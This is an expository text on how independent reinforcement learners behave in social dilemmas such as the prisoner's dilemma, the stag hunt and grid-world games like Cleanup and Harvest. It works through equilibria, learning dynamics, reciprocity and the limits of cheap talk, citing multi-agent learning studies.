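# Escaping bad equilibria in social dilemmas: communication and incentives among independent learners

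## Social dilemmas, Nash equilibria and independent learners

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse when everyone acts selfishly than if everyone had cooperated. In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to every player for each combination of actions. In a shared fishery, for example, each boat earns more by catching more fish, but the stock collapses when every boat does so. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) mentions other examples, such as the yearly upkeep of irrigation systems and a common food store that a group has to fill before winter.

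Economists and psychologists have studied social dilemmas for decades. Computer scientists came to them through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring reward. When several programs learn side by side, each from its own reward, they tend to settle on the selfish outcome. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence for this from as early as 1996. Researchers have since tried to move such learners away from that outcome with messages, gifts, contracts and other devices. Whether a device can work depends on why the learners are stuck, and two small games show how the main reasons differ.

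### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose, at the same moment and only once, to cooperate or to defect. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to make language models cooperate, using a game with the following payoffs. If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defecting earns exactly 1 more in both cases, so a player need not guess what the other will do. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominated, which means that some other action earns more whatever the other players choose.

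A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. It is the only equilibrium of a single round, since every other cell contains at least one cooperator who would gain 1 by defecting. An outcome can be an equilibrium even if both players would gain by changing strategies together, because the definition covers only changes by one player at a time.

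There is another way to read the same numbers: cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. If one player cooperates with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, the first player's expected payoff is

$$1 + 2q - p.$$

The player controls only $p$, which enters with a minus sign. The larger term depends entirely on the other player.

Welfare is the sum of all players' payoffs. It is 4 when both cooperate, 3 when only one does and 2 when neither does. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off, such as moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Game theorists measure how much welfare is lost at equilibrium with the price of anarchy, which is the highest welfare the game allows divided by the welfare of its worst equilibrium. Here it is 4/2, or 2.

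The price of anarchy is worth computing before blaming the learning algorithm. Duque and colleagues studied InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors under climate risk that its designers had built as a social dilemma. They measured a price of anarchy close to 1, meaning that selfish agents lost almost nothing. A clear dilemma appeared only after they multiplied the effect of mitigation spending by 70. One weakness of the ratio is that it depends on where the payoff scale has its zero. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2018) write the prisoner's dilemma as paying a cost to give the other player a larger benefit, with a payoff of 0 each for mutual defection. The incentives are the same, but computing the price of anarchy would require dividing by zero.

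Capraro and Halpern also stress that people often cooperate in one-shot, anonymous versions of these games. They suggest that people carry over from everyday life the belief that others may notice an intention to defect and respond in kind. The equilibrium is therefore a poor forecast of human behaviour. It applies better to a learning agent, which is built to maximise only its reward signal.

### The stag hunt

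In the stag hunt, two players choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and foraging for mushrooms, which anyone can do alone. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, use this version, where $r$ is the loss from hunting alone and equals −2, −6 or −10:

| | Hunt | Forage |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 2, 2 | r, 1 |
| **Forage** | 1, r | 1, 1 |

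No action dominates. Each player's best reply is to match the other's action, so hunting together and foraging together are both equilibria. A third equilibrium, in which both players randomise, is unstable, and learners do not stay there. Hunting together is better for both players, but foraging is safer. Hunting is worth the risk only if the other player hunts with probability above $(1-r)/(2-r)$, which is 3/4 for the mildest loss, 7/8 for the middle one and 11/12 for the heaviest. A learner whose partner starts out acting more or less at random will therefore find that foraging gives a higher payoff.

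Wang and colleagues trained pairs of selfish learners on the game, 1,024 times for each level of risk. The pairs ended up hunting in 25.4% of runs at low risk, 8.6% at medium risk and none at high risk. In the usual terminology, the good equilibrium has a small basin of attraction, meaning that learning leads there from few starting points. More training need not help. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works out the long-run behaviour of players who revise their choices one at a time and occasionally err, in a stag hunt that pays each player 4 for the stag and 3 for the safe option. As errors became rare, the players spent 99.995% of their time at the safe equilibrium.

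### Selecting an equilibrium or changing the game

The price of anarchy is also 2 in this stag hunt, but the price of stability distinguishes the two games. It divides the highest possible welfare by the welfare of the *best* equilibrium. It is 1 in the stag hunt, because the best equilibrium is also the best possible outcome, and 2 in the prisoner's dilemma. Garrido-Merchán observes that the gap between the two measures is exactly what a device for selecting equilibria could recover, and there is no gap in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

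A device can therefore help in one of two ways. It can make learners more likely to reach a better equilibrium that the game already has, which is enough in the stag hunt. Or it can change the game to create a better equilibrium, which is necessary in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. For instance, if a lone defector had to pay the cooperator more than 1, cooperating would become the better reply to either move.

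Tewolde and colleagues prove that several devices, including contracts and mediators, make cooperation possible in equilibrium, but they note that universal defection remains an equilibrium too. Such a device may turn something like a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, where the learners still have to find the good outcome.

Mechanisms that unfold over several steps call for a stricter notion of equilibrium. Suppose that after a round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player may give up 1 unit of payoff to reduce the other's by 3, and both plan to cooperate and to punish a defector. Defecting would now bring 3 − 3 = 0 instead of 2, so neither player gains by changing plans, and the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is not credible, because once a defection has happened, punishing it lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and brings nothing back. The pair of plans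 is therefore not a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which must remain an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points the players never expect to reach. A promise to pay for cooperation fails the same test unless something compels the payment, because once the other player has cooperated, the player who made the promise does better by keeping the money.

### How independent learners update

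An independent learner updates its strategy based on its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Three kinds are common in this field.

A policy-gradient learner stores its strategy, or policy, as a set of adjustable numbers $\theta$ (usually the weights of a neural network) that fix the probability of each action. It acts, sees how much better or worse the result was than expected, and shifts the probabilities accordingly:

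$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability of the action taken, $\eta$ is a small step size, and $A$, the advantage, is the return from the action minus the average return. An action that did better than average becomes more likely. PPO, the most popular variant, also limits how much the policy can change in one update.

A Q-learner keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ of what each action is worth. After each try, it moves the estimate a little towards the reward it received. In games with many steps, it moves the estimate towards a target that also includes the estimated value of the next state. The learner mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random in case another action is better. Wang and colleagues' Q-learners acted at random 30% of the time at first and 1% by the end.

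With no-regret learners the name refers to a guarantee, which several different update rules satisfy. Regret after $T$ rounds is the extra payoff that the best single action would have earned:

$$\max_{a'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u(a', b_t) - u(a_t, b_t) \right],$$

where $u$ is the learner's payoff, $a_t$ its own action and $b_t$ what the others did in round $t$. For a no-regret learner this total, divided by $T$, shrinks to zero. One such rule, multiplicative weights, adds up what each action would have earned so far and gives exponentially more probability to the leaders. In the standard prisoner's dilemma a learner's regret is simply the number of rounds in which it cooperated. The formula holds the others' moves fixed, as if they would have acted the same way regardless.

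All three share that assumption, which is what "independent" means. An agent's update uses neither the other agents' rewards nor the effect of its own behaviour on what they learn. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating other agents as environment is exactly right while their policies stay fixed but wrong once they are learning too, because the best reply keeps moving and stored experience describes how partners used to behave. This matters a great deal in the stag hunt, where the best reply depends on the partner, but hardly at all in one round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is the best reply to any partner.

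In practice, learners can also be only partly independent. In *SocialJax*, a suite of fast test environments, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) train some selfish agents with a single shared neural network. Each agent still learns from its own reward, but sharing the network tends to make them behave alike.

### Public goods, Cleanup and Harvest

The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to any number of players. Each of $N$ players has 1 unit and contributes some part $x_i$ of it to a pool, which grows by a fixed factor and is then split evenly. Player $i$ ends up with

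$$1 - x_i + \rho\,(x_1 + \dots + x_N),$$

where $\rho$, the return to each player per unit contributed, lies between $1/N$ and 1. Because $\rho$ is below 1, a contributor gets back less than they put in. Because it is above $1/N$, the group gets back more. Tewolde and colleagues use three players and a pool that grows by half, so that $\rho$ is 1/2. Everyone ends with 1.5 if all contribute and with 1 if nobody does, while a lone free-rider ends with 2 and a lone contributor with 0.5.

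In these games cooperation is a single choice, but in a sequential social dilemma it is a course of behaviour that agents must learn over many steps in a changing environment. Hughes and colleagues give a definition that covers both. Mutual cooperation must yield a higher payoff than mutual defection and than cooperating among defectors. Defecting must also yield a higher payoff than cooperating when few others cooperate ("fear"), when most others cooperate ("greed"), or in both cases. The prisoner's dilemma has both fear and greed. The stag hunt has only fear, and it counts as a dilemma on this definition but not on the stricter one of Capraro and Halpern, which allows only one equilibrium.

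Two grid worlds from Hughes and colleagues have become standard tests. In both, five agents move around a two-dimensional map and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Each agent sees only a window around itself and can fire a beam that fines another agent.

Cleanup is a public goods problem in which apples grow in a field and waste builds up in a separate body of water. The waste slows apple growth and, past a certain level, stops it. Each episode starts just beyond that level, so no apples grow until an agent leaves the field to clean. Cleaning itself earns no reward, and the apples go to whoever is in the field.

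Harvest is a commons problem, in which agents use up a shared resource. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. An agent does best in the short term by picking every apple in reach, but the group does best over the 1,000-step episode if its members leave some apples in each patch.

Selfish learners do badly in both Clean Up and Harvest. In Guo and colleagues' versions of these games, PPO agents that each learned from their own reward had an average return of 0 in Clean Up, compared with 970 for agents trained on a common reward. In the open version of Harvest, the averages were 67 and 420.

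The two worlds, however, give agents different reasons to defect. When Guo and colleagues mixed cooperative and selfish agents, the reason in Clean Up was greed: apples grew only if at least three agents cleaned, and beyond that number an agent gained by leaving the work to others. In Open Harvest it was fear. One defector was enough to ruin the patches, but an agent whose partners all cooperated did better by cooperating too. This suggests that Harvest is closer to a stag hunt, so a mechanism that raises returns there may only be selecting an equilibrium that already existed. But the comparison covered only two trained kinds of behaviour, and a cleverer form of defection might still do better than cooperation when everyone else cooperates.

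### What messages, transfers and commitments change

Tewolde and colleagues leave cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs, out of their comparison because it cannot resolve a social dilemma. Defection still dominates after the players talk. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for gifts in one-round games. Keeping a gift always gives a player a higher payoff than giving it, so gifts add no new equilibrium in which players don't randomise. A third party, or a device that binds the players, can do more.

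| Device | What it changes in the game | One round of the prisoner's dilemma | Who commits, pays or enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | What players hear before they move | Defection still dominates | Nobody |
| Gifts without conditions | Players may hand over reward alongside any action | Defection still dominates | The giver pays |
| Contracts that all players accept | The payoff to each action, with the total unchanged | Mutual cooperation can become an equilibrium | Players commit to pay; something must enforce it |
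| Mediator | Players may delegate their move | Mutual cooperation can become an equilibrium | The mediator commits to a rule announced in advance |

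## Why selfish learners defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and when they cooperate

### One round

In one round of the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with probability $p$, against a partner who cooperates with probability $q$, expects a payoff of $1 + 2q - p$. A policy-gradient learner moves $p$ in whichever direction raises this payoff, and the slope is the same everywhere:

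$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\,(1 + 2q - p) = -1.$$

The slope does not depend on the partner's behaviour, so the learner cooperates less and less whatever the partner does. In practice, the learner adjusts a parameter $\theta$ that determines its probability of cooperating, $p$. With the usual choice, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the slope in $\theta$ is $-p(1-p)$, so learning slows as $p$ nears 0 or 1 but never reverses. Single updates use sampled rewards and can raise $\theta$ by chance, but the average update lowers it.

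The learners defect because of their reward, not their update rule. Welfare, the sum of both payoffs, is $2 + p + q$ in this game. This has a slope of $+1$ in $p$, so the same algorithm would learn to cooperate if its reward were welfare.

No-regret learners also end up defecting, but for a different reason. Their regret in this game equals the number of rounds in which they cooperated, so the share of such rounds must shrink to zero. After $t$ rounds, defecting would have earned exactly $t$ more than cooperating, so a multiplicative-weights learner with step size $\eta$ cooperates with probability $1/(1+e^{\eta t})$. At $\eta = 0.1$, this probability falls from one half to below 1% in fifty rounds.

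This guarantee can lower the learner's payoff. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Cooperating throughout would earn the learner 2 per round, but its regret would be 1 per round, because the regret formula compares this payoff with the 3 per round that defection would earn if the partner always cooperated. A learner that keeps its regret low must therefore defect almost always, and it earns about 1 per round.

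Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, summarise earlier work on Q-learners that do not remember previous rounds. Full cooperation is never a resting point for these learners. Defection always is, but for some payoffs and exploration rates there is another resting point, where the learner values both actions equally and cooperates part of the time. A Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken, so it may compare a recent estimate with an outdated one.

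### Repetition adds cooperative equilibria

If the same two players meet repeatedly, each can base its next move on the moves in the last round. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight of the next round's payoff relative to the current one. It can also stand for the chance that there is a next round.

A player using grim trigger cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for ever. Two such players earn 2 in every round. A player who breaks the pattern gets 3 once and 1 in each later round. Keeping to it is at least as good if

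$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; 3 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \gamma \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The threat is credible because defecting is the best reply once both players expect defection forever. The pair of strategies is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium and needs no outside enforcer. However, the game must have no known last round. If both players know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first.

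Tit-for-tat also supports cooperation when $\gamma \geq 1/2$, but its threat is less credible. After a lone defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other, each earning 3 and 0 in alternate rounds. A player with $\gamma$ above 1/2 would do better to forgive the defection and return to 2 per round, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one.

Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. A player who defects against Pavlov gains 1 immediately, loses 1 in the next round when both defect, and then returns to mutual cooperation. Because the loss comes a round later, it is discounted to $\gamma$, so in the standard matrix a player gains overall by defecting whenever $\gamma$ is below 1. Pavlov can sustain cooperation only in games where the gain from defecting is smaller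 relative to the loss that follows.

Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor, and it is one of many. By the folk theorem of repeated games, long enough play can support almost any payoffs that give each player more than they can secure alone. Which equilibrium a population reaches depends on how the players learn. The theorem doesn't determine it, as Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*.

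### When a gradient learner becomes more cooperative

Wolfe and Plotkin study *reactive* strategies, which consist of two probabilities: $m$, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and $f$ (for forgiveness), the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. The difference $r = m - f$ measures reciprocity, or how much a player's cooperation depends on the partner's. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player who always defects or always cooperates.

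Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the shares of rounds in which players 1 and 2 cooperate in the long run. Cooperating costs $c$ and gives the partner $b$, so player 1 earns $b x_2 - c x_1$ per round, plus a constant. With $b = 2$, $c = 1$ and a constant of 1, this is the one-round formula again. What has changed is that player 2's cooperation now depends on player 1's:

$$x_2 = f_2 + r_2 x_1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_1 = b f_2 + (b r_2 - c)\,x_1.$$

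Each extra unit of cooperation costs player 1 the amount $c$ and brings back $b r_2$. Raising $m_1$ makes a difference only after rounds in which the partner cooperated, and raising $f_1$ only after rounds in which the partner defected. Allowing for the feedback between the two players, the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial m_1} = (b r_2 - c)\,\frac{x_2}{1 - r_1 r_2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial f_1} = (b r_2 - c)\,\frac{1 - x_2}{1 - r_1 r_2}.$$

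The fractions are never negative, so the sign of both slopes depends only on $b r_2 - c$. A learner becomes more cooperative only if its partner's reciprocity exceeds $c/b$, which is 1/2 in the standard matrix. In a single round the partner can't respond, so $r_2$ is 0 and the slope with respect to the player's own cooperation is again $-1$.

A partner's generosity therefore helps only if it is conditional. For example, in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021), two gradient learners that both start out cooperating unconditionally end in mutual defection, while two that start with tit-for-tat keep cooperating, even though the pairs behave identically at the start.

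The threshold may also explain why randomly initialised pairs usually fail. If a partner's $m$ and $f$ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, its reciprocity exceeds 1/2 with probability only 1/8.

### Why slow learners matter

Wolfe and Plotkin then simulated 2,500 agents with random starting strategies. In each step, every agent played every other agent and calculated the slope of its own average payoff. All the agents then adjusted their strategies along their own slopes at the same time. The benefit was twice the cost, as in the standard matrix.

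The population ended in unconditional defection when every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, but approached generous tit-for-tat when the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average. With varied rates, agents almost always returned cooperation and forgave about half of all defections, and their payoffs were close to those of universal cooperation.

Both populations begin with a collapse in which forgiveness falls to its minimum everywhere. The outcome depends on how much reciprocity remains, and the two slopes above show why learning speed affects this. Early on, partners still cooperate fairly often, so $m$ and $f$ fall together. Once nearly everyone defects, $x_2$ is close to zero, so $m$ hardly moves while $f$ keeps falling. Against a population of pure defectors, $f$ falls 999 times as fast as $m$.

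Fast learners lose both their forgiveness and their readiness to return cooperation in the early phase. A slow learner that started with a high $m$ has barely changed by the time defection takes over. It then loses its forgiveness but stays ready to return cooperation, so it ends up playing something like tit-for-tat. Because Wolfe and Plotkin keep all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, even learners that almost always defect cooperate now and then, and the remaining reciprocators respond. If there are enough reciprocators, the other learners begin to do better by cooperating more.

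When the learning rates were swapped halfway, a population that had gone through the collapse with varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat if all its agents then got the same, sufficiently low rate. A population that had gone through the collapse with equal rates still ended in defection if its rates varied afterwards.

Generous tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of exactly $c/b$, so a partner earns the same whatever it does, all payoff slopes are zero and learning stops. This resting point is not robust, because a small disturbance can push reciprocity below $c/b$. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed such populations 500 times with varied rates and 500 times with equal rates. All agents returned to near-certain reciprocation every time when rates varied, but none ever did when rates were equal.

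In the same simulations, a population with equal learning rates also reached a state close to generous tit-for-tat when a little random noise disturbed each update. An isolated pair of noisy learners still ended in defection. At low ratios of benefit to cost, no amount of variation in learning rates produced cooperation, and in populations of ten the outcome often depended on chance. The agents also have an advantage over ordinary independent learners because they know the exact slope of their payoff against the whole population, which a policy-gradient learner has to estimate from its own play.

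### Learning from many partners

McAvoy and colleagues found cooperation among gradient learners that all had the same learning rate. They gave 1,000 learners somewhat richer strategies, in which a player's next move depends on both players' last moves. The payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Each encounter lasted 10,000 rounds on average, and then both partners adjusted their strategies by one small step along their payoff gradients.

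In fixed pairs, average payoffs fell to just above 1 because only a few pairs cooperated. When learners instead drew a new partner from the whole population before each step, payoffs first dipped and then rose to 3, with everyone cooperating. The mechanism resembles the one in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations. Most learners move towards defection, but a few remain near tit-for-tat, and their partners eventually learn that cooperating with them gives a higher payoff. The result also appeared when learners, instead of following exact slopes, tried a random nearby strategy and kept it if it raised their payoff.

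Switching partners does not always help. McAvoy and colleagues note that if all learners begin by always defecting, no amount of partner switching will stop them defecting, because there is no reciprocity for learning to build on. In the battle of the sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, fixed pairs did better than the mixed population. In prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts where a cooperator and a defector together earn less than two defectors, neither fixed pairs nor the mixed population reliably reached the best payoff.

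Experiments with deep Q-learners suggest the opposite. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 agents on a network, where each played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours. Each agent had its own neural network and saw only its opponent's previous action. The benefit of cooperation was five times the payoff a cooperator gave up, which is more favourable than in the standard matrix. Even so, most runs ended in complete mutual defection when each pair of agents had more than a 20% chance of being neighbours. Agents sustained more cooperation in sparser networks with longer paths between them.

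So having many partners does not help in itself. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which difference is decisive, but one is that McAvoy and colleagues' learners update their strategies using the long-run payoff against a partner's full strategy, whereas these Q-learners use sampled rewards and a single remembered action.

Cooperation also depends on what agents know about each other. When Son and colleagues let agents choose their partners, mutual cooperation became common. It fell below 30% of interactions when agents were told who their opponent was but saw only one past action, because defectors could then pick out unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliate. When agents saw five or ten past actions, it rose back above 50%.

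### Q-learners that leave defection

McAvoy and colleagues point out that a population of gradient learners that always defects is stuck. Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners can start from always defecting and still reach cooperation. Their learners remember the last round, so each learner's Q-table has two estimates for each of the four possible outcomes of that round, one for cooperating next and one for defecting.

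The theorem covers only payoffs under which Pavlov is an equilibrium, which excludes the standard matrix. In the experiments, mutual cooperation pays 3.6, mutual defection 2, a lone defector 3.8 and a lone cooperator 1.8. Defecting gains a player only 0.2 and lowers the partner's payoff by 1.8, so $c/b$ is 1/9, compared with 1/2 in the standard matrix. With these payoffs, Pavlov is an equilibrium when the discount factor is at least 0.125, and Bertrand and colleagues use 0.6.

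Both players begin by defecting, in a state where both have just defected, and some estimates for cooperating are optimistic. With these numbers, the value of cooperating after mutual defection has to start between 5 and 6.5. The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation has to start between 6.5 and 9, and above that of defecting after mutual defection. Learning without random exploration then goes through three phases:

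1. Both players keep defecting and earn 2 per round, so their estimate for defecting after mutual defection sinks towards 5. At some point it drops below the untested estimate for cooperating, and both players cooperate.
2. They now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation drifts towards 6.5, until it falls below the estimate for continuing to cooperate.
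3. Both players cooperate in every round, which is what Pavlov prescribes. The estimate for cooperating climbs towards 9, its true value, and nothing changes any more.

The players try cooperation because they start out optimistic about its value and have not yet learned to lower their estimate. This optimism helps them escape mutual defection, just as surviving reciprocators help a population of gradient learners escape it. Bertrand and colleagues show in simulations that the players do not escape if one of the starting conditions is not met.

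A second theorem gives a weaker result for learners that explore at random. If the exploration rate and step size are small enough, they reach either Pavlov or the alternating pattern of the second phase with high probability. In the simulations, cooperation was common at low exploration rates and disappeared when agents explored 20% of the time. Deep Q-networks behaved similarly after training against a random opponent, which left them in a suitable starting state.

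The proof's main weakness is that it assumes self-play, in which both players use and update one shared Q-table. When the table's preferred move after mutual defection changes, both players switch in the same round. They are then choosing between both defecting and both cooperating, which isn't a dilemma. With separate tables, a player who switched alone would earn 1.8 and learn not to cooperate after mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that the proof depends on this assumption. They cite simulations in which separate learners still play Pavlov most of the time, though they keep moving between strategies.

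Cooperation between learners isn't always desirable. Bertrand and colleagues are interested in sellers' pricing algorithms that learn to collude, keeping prices high at customers' expense. They cite evidence from German petrol stations, where profit margins rose with algorithmic pricing only when several competitors had adopted it.

### From repeated games to grid worlds

In a sequential social dilemma, agents also have to learn how to cooperate or defect. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) showed early on how much this matters by training pairs of independent deep Q-learners on two games.

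In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Hitting earns no reward, but a player hit twice leaves the game for a while, and the other has the apples to itself. Agents learned to shoot often when apples were scarce and removal lasted long, but mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey, and both earn more if they are close together when it is caught. Agents hunted together more when the bonus for joint captures was larger.

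Leibo and colleagues estimated payoffs by matching aggressive policies against peaceful ones in Gathering, and lone hunters against joint hunters in Wolfpack. They found prisoner's dilemmas in both games, but larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. They attribute this to a difference in which behaviour is harder to learn. Defecting is harder in Gathering because hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples. In Wolfpack, cooperating is harder because hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone.

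In both games, agents with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to future rewards, defected more. A high discount factor helps deter defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because it makes the threat of punishment effective, but in Gathering it makes an attack worthwhile, because the extra apples come only after the rival is gone.

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, found something similar in a stag hunt on a five-by-five grid. They trained pairs of PPO agents with separate networks. Agents received 25 each for catching the stag together and 2 for a plant, and lost 1 for meeting the stag alone. If hunting were a single move, it would be the better choice whenever the partner hunts with a probability above 3/26, or about 12%. In five of eight variants, agents learned to hunt together most of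 the time. In the other three, they learned to forage almost exclusively, although the rewards were the same. The stag moved at random in all three, but it also did so in one of the five successful variants, so random movement cannot be the whole explanation. The difficulty of catching the stag held the agents back more than the payoffs did.

Recent baselines from Guo and colleagues cover a wider range, with PPO agents trained in nine environments on either their own reward or a common reward. Besides Clean Up and Harvest, these include Coins, where taking the other player's coins harms that player, and Coop Mining, where agents can mine iron alone or more valuable gold together. In Mushrooms, some mushrooms reward only the other agents, and in Gift Refinement, tokens gain value when an agent gives them away. In Prisoner's Dilemma Arena, agents collect "cooperate" or "defect" tokens before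 they meet. The last column shows whether the main reason to defect is fear of other defectors or greed when the others cooperate.

| Environment | Own reward | Common reward | Own as share of common | Main motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 970 | 0% | Greed |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 420 | 16% | Fear |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 342 | 20% | Fear |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 338 | 21% | Fear |
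| Gift Refinement | 105 | 505 | 21% | Fear |
| Coins | 39 | 164 | 24% | Fear |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 398 | 58% | Fear |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 726 | 61% | Greed |
| Prisoner's Dilemma Arena | 144 | 227 | 63% | Greed |

Selfish agents did worse than agents with a common reward in every environment, but the gap varied greatly. In Gift Refinement, selfish agents passed on almost no tokens. In Coop Mining, where mining gold requires cooperation, they mined 298 units of gold, against 522 for agents with a common reward. In some environments, agents that shared only part of their rewards did better than those with a common reward.

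As in Harvest: Open, low returns in all six environments where fear is the main motive to defect show only that selfish learning failed to reach cooperation, not that cooperation is unstable. In Guo and colleagues' plotted training curves, selfish agents got mostly low returns even though they shared a network. Bertrand and colleagues prove that players who share a Q-table learn to cooperate, but their proof also relies on the players starting out optimistic and facing a weak temptation to defect.

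### How far the claim holds

Gradient and no-regret learners provably defect in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Gradient learners with reactive strategies also defect in repeated play against any partner whose reciprocity is below $c/b$. In repeated and sequential games more generally, defection is common but not guaranteed, and it can depend on the learning rates, the starting values, the choice of partners, or which behaviour is easier to learn. We can infer little from these results about language models, which start the game with habits from earlier training.

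Cooperation among selfish learners in a one-round prisoner's dilemma is good evidence that the method used to produce it has changed the incentives. In a repeated game or a grid world, noisier updates or a different starting point might have produced the same improvement. Any such method, including making each learner anticipate its partner's next update, therefore has to outperform ordinary selfish learners that had a fair chance to cooperate on their own.

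## Messages that bind no one: what cheap talk does among selfish learners

The simplest approach is to let the players talk before they move. Such cheap talk binds nobody and needs no one to pay incentives or enforce promises. Studies of it seem to contradict each other. Some learners ignore the channel, while pairs of language models more than triple their joint earnings when they can talk. Most of the disagreement comes from which game the agents were playing and whether they were still learning.

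### A promise in one round of the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose each player sends either "I will cooperate" or "I will defect" before a single round of the standard prisoner's dilemma. Both read the messages and then move simultaneously. This game is easiest to analyze backwards, starting from the move.

Player 1 has sent message $m$ and received $m'$. Player 2 now cooperates with some probability $q(m, m')$, which may depend on what both of them said. If player 1 cooperates with probability $p$, its expected payoff is

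$$1 + 2\,q(m, m') - p.$$

The messages may have changed $q$, but the slope in $p$ is still $-1$. Player 1 therefore does best to defect after every pair of messages, and so does player 2.

At the message stage, the partner will defect after either message, so both earn the sender 1. An honest convention could not survive either. If listeners cooperated more often after "I will cooperate", every speaker would want to send it, including those about to defect, and listeners would then learn nothing from it.

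In what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, messages carry no information and listeners ignore them. Garrido-Merchán points out that when players gain a communication channel, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium with babbling added. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection with babbling.

Among independent learners, a message affects the speaker's reward only through the listener's reaction. Early in training, the listener may happen to cooperate more after one symbol than after the other, so the speaker learns to send the first. The listener then sees that symbol more often, and each time learns that defecting yields 1 more reward than cooperating. Once the listener defects after both symbols, the choice of symbol no longer affects the speaker's reward. A training run that ends with an unused channel has thus converged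 to an equilibrium, and a larger channel would not help.

### A promise in the stag hunt

Talk can do more in the stag hunt, where a player's best action depends on what the partner does. Suppose both players say "I will hunt", and each hunts only if both have said so. Hunting then earns each player 2 and foraging earns 1, so both hunt, and this is an equilibrium. They earn no more than they would by hunting together without talking, but talking gives them a way to reach that outcome.

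The promises need not be perfectly reliable. Suppose half of all players intend to hunt and always announce it, while a forager falsely announces hunting with probability $x$. An announcement of hunting is then true with probability $1/(1+x)$. When the loss from hunting alone is −2, hunting is worthwhile if the other player will hunt with probability above 3/4, so the listener can tolerate foragers who lie up to a third of the time. When the loss is −10, the threshold rises to 11/12, and the listener can tolerate foragers who lie only up to 1/11 of the time.

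In this version of the game, a forager earns 1 whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing by falsely promising to hunt. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann objected that foragers would lie in other versions. Suppose a forager earns 1.5 when the other player hunts, perhaps because it then has the mushrooms to itself. Hunting together is still an equilibrium, since it earns each player 2. But a player who intends to forage now also wants the other to hunt. Players would therefore say "I will hunt" whether they intended to hunt or forage, and the promise would be as uninformative as in the prisoner's dilemma.

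Joseph Farrell, another game theorist, replied that a promise is credible if the speaker would want to keep it when the listener believes it. A promise to hunt in the stag hunt passes this test, even with Aumann's payoffs, because hunting is the best reply to a partner who hunts. A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma fails, because the speaker would rather defect. Aumann's test also requires that a speaker who does not intend to hunt would not want the listener to believe the promise.

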